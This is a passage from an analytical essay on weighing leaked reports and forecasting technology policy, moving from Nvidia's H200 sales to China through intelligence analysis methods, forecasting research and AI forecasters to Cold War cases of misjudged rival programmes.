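| 8 July: limited purchases, perhaps under 200,000 | Well supported by later sales | Right up to 25 October |

The report of 28 January did not predict when the chips would arrive, so its readers are partly responsible for the wrong forecast. An analyst who responded to it by giving an 80% chance that 100,000 chips would be delivered by the end of May would have a Brier score of 0.64, compared with 0.04 for an analyst who noticed the unfinished conditions and gave a 20% chance.

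Three of the four delivery forecasts were correct, but someone who ignored every leak and always predicted that fewer than 200,000 H200s would arrive in the next few months would have been right every time. Leaks were most useful in this case when they described a change. The July leak hinted that sales would go from nothing in the spring to $2.4 billion in the autumn. Always predicting a low number gave no hint of that rise.

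The decision column is also less certain than it looks. Beijing has published no order on the H200, so the only evidence that customs barred the chip is the sources' accounts and the shipments that did not arrive. Four leaks about one company's chips are too few to establish how reliable such sources are.

### When purchases give the wrong idea

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips by January but had bought fewer than 165,000 by late October. When a seller rations a product, buyers have a reason to ask for more than they expect to get, so orders can far exceed sales. The same caution applies to an October 2026 Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price. Still, that order counts against reading the H200 restrictions as a sign that Beijing wanted its companies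 to stop using American chips altogether.

Purchases can also rise because buyers expect a ban. For example, a company that normally buys 5,000 foreign chips a quarter might hear that its government will soon ban them and buy 20,000 at once. An analyst who sees only the sales figure might conclude that the government is relaxing its policy when it is about to tighten it. Some of Nvidia's $2.4 billion may have come from buyers who feared that one government or the other would end the arrangement. It would have been a mistake to project the same sales into the next quarter.

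Companies may also cut their purchases without being ordered to. If officials ask a developer why it needs foreign chips, its managers may cancel a purchase to stay on good terms with the ministry. Sales then fall as they would under a ban, even though officials have decided nothing and could approve the next request. The weak H20 sales of 2025 would look much the same with or without a ban.

Sellers also misjudge policy. Restarting H200 production in March was expensive, so the decision was credible evidence of what Nvidia expected. But it was a poor guide to what Beijing would do, since Nvidia still had no Chinese revenue from the chip two months later. The company was also trying to influence policy in Washington. Huang told investors that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, which supported his case for looser American controls.

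Chips still reach China through smuggling and resale when every official channel is closed. Reuters' sources said small quantities of H200s were reaching the mainland through intermediaries. One source put the asking price of an eight-chip H200 server at more than 6 million yuan in late October, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow it to sell to China, were offered for more than 20 million yuan. Street prices can help check claims that a ban has ended, because they should fall quickly once large legal shipments begin.

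Chinese companies can also put their computers abroad. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with a cloud company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysian data centres, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That is slightly more than Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in its best quarter of 2026, and the Blackwell chips are newer and more powerful. None of these systems would appear in Chinese import data, so an analyst who relied on those data would greatly underestimate ByteDance's computing power.

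## How well people weigh sources: experiments and scored forecasts

Anyone following Nvidia's China sales in 2026 had to combine two apparently contradictory leaks, several uninformative replies from the foreign ministry and a set of company accounts. Intelligence agencies teach their staff rules for this kind of work, and psychologists have tested some of them on working analysts. One of the best-known techniques did not make the analysts more accurate, but applying simple arithmetic to their answers did.

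### The American standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets nine "tradecraft" standards for American intelligence agencies in its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Several apply directly to leaks. Analysts must describe a source's access, motives and possible bias, and consider whether someone is trying to deceive them. They must also separate what a source reported from their own assumptions, assess alternative explanations, and name developments that would change their judgement.

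In July 2026 Reuters cited three people who described meetings about limiting foreign access to Chinese AI models. An analyst who concludes from this reporting that the ministry will impose limits is making a judgement that depends on the assumption that the sources were not passing on a threat the ministry wanted foreigners to hear. Because the assumption is so important, the analyst has to state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.

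The directive also gives words of probability a fixed meaning.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

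Expressing probabilities in words loses information. The 20% base-rate forecast for China's export catalogue could be called either "very unlikely" or "unlikely", and "likely" covers everything from 55% to 80%. If an analyst correctly puts an event at 80% and writes "likely", a reader who assumes the middle of the range, 67.5%, will have an expected Brier score about 0.016 worse, which is a small but avoidable loss on one forecast.

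Likelihood is separate from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But confidence and likelihood are not fully independent. It makes no sense, for example, to write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow and then report low confidence in that judgement (National Intelligence University [NIU], 2024). Low confidence fits a forecast of 20% much better, particularly one based on three past cases. Readers then know that the number could change a lot when new evidence arrives.

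Agencies grade their reports against these standards, but *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes two experiments in which people had trouble applying the criteria reliably. A report can also meet all the procedural standards and still be wrong about the future.

### Grading a leak with a letter and a number

The Admiralty code grades the source and the information separately. British naval intelligence developed it during World War II, and NATO still uses it. *Admiralty Scale*, a machine-readable version, gives these labels.

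| Source | Reliability | Information | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A newspaper reader has to decide whether to grade the news agency or its informants. Reuters might earn a B as an agency, but its three unnamed informants can only get an F, because nobody outside Reuters knows their record. The July story was perhaps an F3. AsiaOne's later mention of it was not independent, so it could not raise the 3 to a 1.

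The code can also lead graders to mark down news of a change. Under NATO's wording, which Valentina Dragos reproduces in a note for researchers, information that "positively contradicts previously reported information" gets a 5, or "improbable". A strict grader could therefore have given a 5 to the January 2026 report that Beijing had approved H200 imports, because it seemed to contradict the earlier customs leak.

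In practice, people don't rate the two scales independently. A 1968 study found that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as B2 and C3. In 1975, Samet asked US Army captains which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, based on two reports with different grades, such as A3 and C1. The captains also gave a probability for each grade. In a third of cases, these probabilities did not support the same captain's choice.

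In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) report two experiments with a total of 57 analysts. The analysts judged twice how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate. Their two answers differed more when the grade's letter and number clashed, as in A5 or E1.

That finding has not held up well. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, repeated the task with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. They noticed that the earlier measure tended to show less error for answers close to 0 or 100, where people put A1 and E5. Using a measure that mildly penalised extreme answers, they found that analysts were most consistent on partly matched grades such as A3, with a medium-sized advantage of 0.65 standard deviations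 over fully matched grades. The 2023 data showed the same pattern when reanalysed this way. Since each measure favours some answers over others, the effect of clashing grades remains unsettled.

The wording of the question also mattered. Analysts rated E1, confirmed information from an unreliable source, as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, improbable information from a reliable one (a difference of 0.27 standard deviations), but they preferred A5 when asked which information was more trustworthy. A manager who asks "Do you trust this story?" may get a different ranking from one who asks "Is it true?", and a forecaster needs the answer to the second question. None of these experiments checked grades against real events, so they don't show how often a B2 report turns out to be true.

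### The appeal of a secret

Readers favor leaked reports before examining their sources. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) describes three experiments that varied whether foreign policy information was presented as secret or public. In one task, described in the New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, people read two real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries, one from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council.

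People rated a paper's quality higher when it was labeled secret. In the second experiment in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013), secret papers averaged 7.46 on an 11-point scale and public ones 6.93. The difference was small, but the label also affected how people made and judged decisions. In the first experiment, people gave secret information more weight when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the third, they rated other people's decisions more favorably when those decisions were based on secret information.

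A commenter on Richey's post, signing as Dick Heuer, objected to calling this a bias. Richards Heuer was a CIA veteran who wrote a standard book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. The commenter argued that secret reports may be more accurate than newspaper stories, and if so, trusting them more is sensible. Another commenter, Kristan Wheaton, replied that the participants had rated the same information differently.

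A "secret" label is useful evidence to someone who knows nothing else about a document. It should matter much less to a reader who can judge the content, as the people in the experiment could. One way to check a leaked AI rule is to imagine the same claim in a ministry's routine newsletter and ask whether it would still seem important.

In two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) found that anonymous statements by officials increased public support for using military force, because people inferred that the policy would succeed.

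### Counting one source several times

Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) tested how well people allow for reports that share an origin. Participants estimated a hidden number from the estimates of four equally reliable computers. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one other computer's.

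Suppose the first computer reports 20 and the other three each report 8. The best estimate is their average, 11. Someone in the second group sees 20, 14, 14 and 14, and can work out the original figures by doubling each 14 and subtracting 20. Anyone who averages the numbers on the screen gets 15.5, because the first computer's 20 is included in all four.

Many people made this mistake to some degree, while others avoided it completely. Most could do the math needed to find the right answer. They went wrong because they did not think about where the numbers came from, and drawing their attention to the original estimates had a large effect.

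Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found a similar failure with news articles in *The Illusion of Consensus*. Across four experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion when several articles relied on one primary source as when each article had its own. This happened even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) showed that this was partly because people were unsure whether the sources were independent. When the experimenters made the independence obvious, people gave it more weight.

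Newspapers seldom make it obvious whether two stories share a source, because each may cite "people familiar with the matter" without identifying them. The experiments suggest an easy remedy, which is to write down the original source of every claim before estimating any probability.

### A matrix of competing hypotheses

Heuer also devised the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst lists the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes items that fit every explanation equally well, then adds up only the negative scores. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst tests how far the result depends on a few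 key items, reports the conclusion and lists what to watch for next.

In an invented case, a newspaper reports that country A's technology ministry plans to license exports of AI models.

| Evidence | The ministry will issue the rule | It is considering the rule but will drop it | It planted the story as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two company employees who attended a meeting describe the plan | 1 | 1 | −1 |
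| The ministry advertises for licence examiners | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| The rule is missing from the ministry's annual plan | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| The ministry declines to comment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of negative scores** | **−1** | **−1** | **−3** |

The matrix makes a plant look unlikely, but it leaves the first two explanations tied because the method doesn't count the job advertisement's strong support for the first. Adding the positive scores would put the first explanation ahead, 2 to 1.

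Neither total includes the base rate. Suppose ministries drop three such proposals for every one they issue, and the combined evidence is twice as likely if the ministry will issue the rule as if it will drop it. The evidence then moves the odds of the rule being issued from 1:3 to 2:3. The better forecast is still that the ministry will drop it, which the matrix doesn't show.

### What happened when analysts used it

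A 2009 US government handbook called ACH "highly effective" without citing evidence. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were randomly assigned to take a half-day ACH course and then use the technique, while the others worked as they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages. They also knew how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes.

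| Result | Used ACH | Used no set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from the right probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total probability given to the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Tied two or more tribes in the ranking | 80% | 19% |

Random numbers would have missed by 33 points on average, so neither group did well. The gap of about five points between the groups could be due to chance. But the plausible effects of ACH ranged from reducing the error by two points to increasing it by 11, so a large benefit is unlikely.

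The last three rows come from *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), which examined the written work of the same 50 analysts, so the two papers count as one experiment. Only five of the 25 ACH analysts ranked the tribes by negative evidence alone, as they had been taught. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better approach. Only one applied the scoring scale consistently.

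Analysts who used ACH did recognise much better which facts were informative. The correlation between their ratings and a mathematical measure of usefulness was 0.68, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But they didn't turn this knowledge into better probabilities. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami suspect that ACH's scoring rule is the cause, because it reduces each fact to one of three values and ignores support for a hypothesis.

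Small differences in how people use the scale can reverse the ranking. Suppose three colleagues agree that five items count weakly against explanation A and three items count more strongly against B. All three score A at −5. B could score −6, −5 or −3, depending on how readily each colleague uses −2, so one favours A, another sees a tie and the third favours B.

Other tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been no more encouraging. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants without analytic experience. Whitesmith tested the version that the British Cabinet Office taught in 2016 and 2017, and found that it did not reduce the share of participants who showed confirmation bias or gave too much weight to evidence because of the order in which they saw it.

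### The case for keeping ACH

Supporters of ACH can point to a 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart, which judged the method effective and its evidence base highly credible, although the studies it covered were small and some had no proper control group. Supporters also say that ACH is meant to rank explanations rather than produce exact probabilities, but the ACH group's rankings were barely closer to the right order than the other group's, with average correlations of 0.29 and 0.24.

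They can also object that real intelligence problems don't come with four neat options and exact percentages. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami accept this but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should work on a hard one. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the task listed all four tribes and so could not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed. In a leak case that may be the most valuable step, since many readers never consider that a ministry might have planted the story.

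A matrix may also help a team find out where its members disagree, as Heuer argued, although Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for this. ACH makes sense as a checklist for generating explanations and spotting uninformative evidence, but the probabilities should come from somewhere else.

### Bayesian training and simple corrections

One alternative is to teach Bayes' rule with counts of cases instead of percentages. Suppose there are 100 proposed rules, and ministries issue 10 of them. If newspapers leak five of those 10 and nine of the other 90, then five of the 14 leaked proposals become rules, or 36%. The odds calculation for a first leak gives the same answer, but many people find counts easier to follow.

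In a 2015 experiment, Mandel gave 43 intelligence analysts brief instruction of this kind. Afterwards their probabilities were more consistent with each other and closer to those given by Bayes' rule. He tested them immediately before and after the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasted or carried over to their daily work.

Correcting the numbers afterwards needs no training. Probabilities for a complete set of alternatives must add up to 100%, and the British analysts' totals were far above that. Suppose someone gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four possible dates for a rule, including "never", for a total of 120%. Taking five points off each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%, which is the smallest change that brings the total to 100%.

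Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami applied this correction to all 50 analysts' answers and cut their average error by 35%. Averaging the whole group's corrected answers brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people. Dividing each probability by the sum of the probabilities worked slightly better than subtracting in this task.

Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so some of that improvement is weak evidence of the analysts' skill. But averaging the analysts' answers also steadily improved the order of the tribes as the group grew, which averaging random numbers did not. A small think tank could copy the method in an afternoon by having three people write down their forecasts separately, making each set add up to 100% and taking the mean. If all three have read the same leaked report, averaging will not remove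 the error it caused.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Besides running laboratory experiments, researchers can score intelligence agencies' forecasts once the outcomes are known. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). Unusually, the unit that wrote the reports attached numerical probabilities to its judgements.

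The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074. Someone who gave every event the overall base rate would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' score was about 70% lower. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling events that would happen from events that would not.

Most of their remaining miscalibration came from underconfidence. If the events a unit rates at 75% happen 90% of the time, it should report 90% when it would otherwise say 75%. Mandel and Barnes found that adjusting the forecasts this way made them substantially better calibrated. An analyst with only 20 scored forecasts should not make this adjustment, because 20 are too few to tell underconfidence from luck.

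The Canadian results are impressive, but the analysts chose what to forecast. A report on a region contains many fairly safe judgements, for example that a president will still be in office in six months. Forecasts of whether a ministry will issue a new AI rule by April are probably harder, and 0.074 would be a very ambitious target for them.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market, where participants trade shares in possible outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Several hundred people across the intelligence agencies traded regularly, using points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner posted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports as questions on the market.

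The reports used words rather than numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probability was 0.114 closer to the outcome than the report's. If a report implied a 60% chance of something that then happened, a typical market price would have been about 71%. Reading the reports did not, on average, make the five analysts' own forecasts more accurate.

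Mandel urged caution in a reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, and the study's design gives good reasons for it. For 16 of the questions, only one reader supplied the probability. Readers' own opinions also seem to have influenced how they interpreted the reports, since 61% of their interpretations leaned the same way as their personal forecasts. Stastny and Lehner took the market price on the day the reader responded, sometimes months after the report was written, so traders may have had newer information than its authors.

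### Whether secret material helped

The market ran on a classified network, and both its traders and the reports' authors had access to secrets. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about methods but none about the value of secret information. The Canadian study also lacked a comparison group without access to secrets.

The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast geopolitical events from public information. About an hour of training in base rates and other basic methods improved their accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. The project put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams and used a formula to combine their answers,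 giving more weight to people with good records.

Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market on the same questions, and found the project's best combined forecasts about a third more accurate. The popular claim that amateurs beat spies by 30% comes from this comparison. Leech and Yagudin of Arb Research pointed out in 2022 that much of the gap came from how each side combined its forecasts. The project had also run a prediction market, which was only about as accurate as the classified one.

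So the volunteers in the like-for-like comparison were as accurate as professionals who could read secret files. *Are markets more accurate than polls* supports the point about method with evidence from a geopolitical market, where a good formula for combining the traders' own stated probabilities was at least as accurate as the market price.

Secret information can still be useful. The tournament's questions had to have answers that outsiders could check, which excluded many of the matters on which secret information would help most. For example, an intercepted phone call could settle whether a Chinese ministry has privately told three companies to stop releasing their models, while even a thousand well-trained volunteers could only guess. The tournament suggests that good methods can make up for a lack of secret access on questions such as whether the same ministry will publish a rule by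 a certain date.

### Forecasting technology policy

CSET launched Foretell in 2020 to apply these methods to technology and security. Volunteers answered measurable forecasting questions that CSET had derived from broader ones, such as where US-China relations were heading. The project moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and RAND later took it over as the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

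A crowd's past forecasts can also help an analyst estimate the likelihood ratios of leaked reports. Suppose a crowd gives a Chinese export rule a 20% chance on Monday, a leak appears on Tuesday, and the forecast rises to 40% by Wednesday. The odds rose from 1:4 to 2:3, so the crowd gave the leak a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Repeating this over many leaks and checking the outcomes would show whether the crowd reacts too much or too little.

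The main obstacle to telling good forecasters from worse ones is the small number of AI rules to forecast. Imagine 20 unrelated questions, each with a true probability of 30%. One forecaster always says 30% and another always says 50%. The first is better, but the second would equal or beat the first's Brier score about 23% of the time by luck. Comparing forecasters on real questions is even harder, because a single trade deal between Washington and Beijing could decide half of the questions at once.

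Commercial forecasters have much longer records in other fields. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) reports an average calibration error below one percentage point across 1,141 of the company's resolved markets over 12 years. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project, found its own superforecasters more accurate than the betting site Polymarket on central bank decisions.

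Central bank decisions are unusually convenient to forecast because the banks meet on published dates, choose among a few possible interest rates and announce the result the same day. China's commerce ministry has no deadline for its export catalogue and can change both its contents and its publication date. A good record on interest rates is some evidence of general skill, but it doesn't show that the forecaster understands Chinese ministries.

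### AI forecasters

AI systems can now do much of this work and update hundreds of forecasts every morning. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks their progress with ForecastBench, which tests models on questions whose answers are not yet known. In October 2025, superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

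That gap should not be treated as current, because the leading models of December 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4.5. Systems built for forecasting were already competitive with strong human forecasters in 2025. One from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in that summer's Metaculus Cup, which included many questions on world politics.

ForecastBench mixes questions about events with questions about economic and other data series. It gives some models the current market price for questions from prediction markets, and a model can do well on those questions by staying close to the price. It would have no market price for a new question about an obscure Chinese ministry, so its forecast would depend on how it read the news.

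A system that searches the web for a leaked AI rule may retrieve 30 articles that all repeat one Reuters story and count them as separate confirmations. Users can test for this by comparing the system's forecast when given only the original story with its forecast when also given ten rewritten copies. If the copies add no new information, the probability should stay the same.

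## Past misreadings of rivals' technology policy

Forecasting tournaments mostly use questions that resolve within months, but a rival's technology programme can run for decades, and outsiders may not learn what it really was until an archive opens or an official confesses. In the five cases below, later evidence shows reasonably well what the rival was doing. Each account covers, in order, official statements, leaks, what outsiders could observe, what analysts concluded and what emerged later.

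### The Soviet computer network

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. By the early 1960s, Soviet scientists called almost any use of computers "cybernetics". In October 1961 the Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to apply cybernetics widely in industry, planning and management. To coincide with it, the Academy of Sciences published a book proposing a national network of computer centres to help run the economy. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes the American reaction in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009).

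Leaks played little part. American analysts worked largely from Soviet publications, whose authors were campaigning for their own proposals. Physical evidence of the programme was scarce. Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, toured the Soviet Union in 1964 to see its results, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

CIA analysts mistook the plans of Soviet cybernetics enthusiasts for government policy. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led the agency's task force on Soviet cybernetics, was briefing the attorney general and other officials when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics.

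Some experts disagreed at once. On 1 November the economist Kenneth Arrow compared the Soviet work on mathematical planning to what American companies were already doing. He added that nobody had worked out how to use the mass of economic data the Soviets were collecting. Arrow later sat on a panel that Wiesner set up to study the threat. Another member, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, recalled that the panel called the CIA's report "a fairy story". He pointed out that confirming the threat would have brought American AI research all the money it could use. The panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination, and the CIA went on issuing warnings.

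| American expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1962: by 1970, self-teaching computers may be managing whole groups of industries | The Soviet Union never built the national network |
| 1964: engineers are planning a computing centre on a chosen site in Moscow | The institute responsible had no building of its own until the mid-1970s |
| 1965: regional networks will link computer centres by 1967 | In 1967 the institute got its first computer and put it in a local high school |

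In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters describes many attempts to build a Soviet computer network between 1959 and 1989, all of which failed. The Party's 1961 programme was good evidence of intention, but it did not show that anyone had agreed to pay for a network. Officials at every level resisted because computers threatened to take over some of their decisions. Gerovitch reports in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the armed forces also disliked a proposal to let civilian planners use military computers in peacetime. When economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share its own network in the mid-1960s, it replied, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." An analyst reading the programme could have asked which officials would lose power if it succeeded, and whether they could stop it.

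### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project caused similar alarm twenty years later, although it had a real budget and laboratory. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented the plan to foreign experts in Tokyo in October 1981 and opened a research institute the next year. Within ten years, the institute was supposed to develop machines that could reason from large stores of knowledge, understand speech and translate languages.

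Leaks mattered little here too, since the ministry published its goals and welcomed foreign visitors. Outsiders could also see that eight Japanese manufacturers lent researchers to the institute while the ministry provided the money. The companies may have doubted that the project would pay off, but the funding arrangement was weak evidence of this, since a company that believed in the project would also have been glad to let the government fund it.

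In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their widely read book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take the lead in computing. Feigenbaum had co-founded AI companies, so he stood to benefit from greater concern about Japan. American computer companies had already formed a joint research consortium, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme that spent about $1 billion on computing and AI over the next decade. Britain started its own £350 million programme.

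The alarm was reasonable at the time. In the late 1970s the same ministry had organised a joint project on chip manufacturing, and by the early 1980s Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips. But one success is too little evidence for a reliable base rate. With the correction used for the export catalogue, one success in one attempt gives an estimated 67% chance of success, and a forecaster should have gone lower because the new goals were much harder.

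By 1992 Japan had spent more than $400 million on the project. The institute had built parallel computers with up to 512 processors, about half the planned number, and written experimental programs for tasks such as legal reasoning. It had not met its goals for speech and translation. Ordinary computers had improved so fast that few customers wanted specialised ones, and the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

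American analysts had read the ministry's intention and decision correctly, but they misjudged whether the technology would work and whether people would buy it. A spy inside the ministry would not have helped much, because Japanese officials had made the same mistake.

### A true statement that Moscow disbelieved

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969) presented the decision as one of several disarmament initiatives. His internal orders matched his public position. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* reproduces the order, which confined the programme to defensive research but still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was necessary to plan defences. Work that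 complied with the order could therefore look like weapons research to an outsider.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had urged the White House to renounce biological weapons. He explained in an interview for PBS's *Plague War* that the United States could already destroy whole countries with nuclear weapons, so it had no reason to pioneer another way of doing so that others could copy. A Soviet analyst could have worked out this motive without any secret source.

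The leak in this case was an American lie. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that from 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army sent messages through a double agent claiming that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

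The deception worked like a planted news story, except that it went through spies instead of the press. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identified one of the channels as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans. The deception was also hard to undo. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, asks who would have believed an American statement that the earlier intelligence had been fabricated.

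Outsiders' observations mostly supported Nixon. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that American and foreign journalists watched the disposal of the weapons between 1970 and 1972. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, but the conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial.

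Other public evidence was misleading. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article about weapons that would harm only people of particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, Zilinskas explains, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea. Soviet officers probably read it as a sign of American policy, although it was only one doctor's article.

The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In 1972 Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, while expanding its own programme into the largest in the world.

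It is less clear whether Soviet leaders believed what the KGB told the scientists. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme before he defected, came to think the most senior officials had known the truth and used the story to motivate their staff, a view quoted in The New York Review of Books's review of his memoir. Zilinskas also thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known, but he does not assume they told the decision-makers.

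Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme was operating. Suppose an analyst in 1971 gave the programme a 50% chance of existing, and each year of spying had a 10% chance of finding it if it existed. After 20 years without a discovery, the analyst should have lowered the probability to about 11%. But Soviet officials could explain the lack of evidence by saying that the work had moved to universities and private companies, and someone who accepted that explanation would have learned almost nothing from 20 years of failed searches.

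### How well the disinformation story holds up

The evidence that Americans sent the false messages is much stronger than the evidence that the messages changed Soviet policy. The timing is consistent with an effect, because Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of the expansion to the end of 1971, a few months after the messages stopped. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that a false belief about American anthrax production "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the same book more cautiously, saying that the deception may have reinforced what Moscow already believed.

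Zilinskas's 2016 study lists six factors behind the Soviet decision, and American disinformation is not among them. It gives a leading role to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics, which the state had suppressed for decades. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that if scientists asked the Party to fund medicines, nobody would pay, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine.

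Neither side has the records it needs. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed weren't senior enough to know why the leadership made its decision. Leitenberg reports that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages, but officials wrote those papers at least about 15 years after the decision. The deception probably made a true statement harder for Moscow to believe. It is much less likely to have caused the Soviet programme, which had existed since 1928 and had its own powerful supporters.

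### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological plant. Local officials blamed contaminated black-market meat, and Moscow later gave foreign governments the same explanation. That November a Russian émigré magazine in West Germany reported that an explosion at an army factory had released anthrax bacteria and killed about a thousand people. The Soviet news agency TASS denied the report and blamed an outbreak among farm animals.

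The magazine exaggerated the number of deaths, which later reports put at between 66 and 105. It may also have been wrong about the explosion, because Alibek says workers restarted the plant without replacing a filter. But it was right that anthrax had escaped from a military plant into the air. An analyst who rejected the whole story because of the death toll would have missed the leak.

Western investigators could not visit the city for years, so they relied mainly on émigrés, intelligence and whatever Moscow chose to show them. The deaths continued for about six weeks, which seemed to fit contaminated meat better than a single cloud of bacteria, because people might have eaten the meat at different times.

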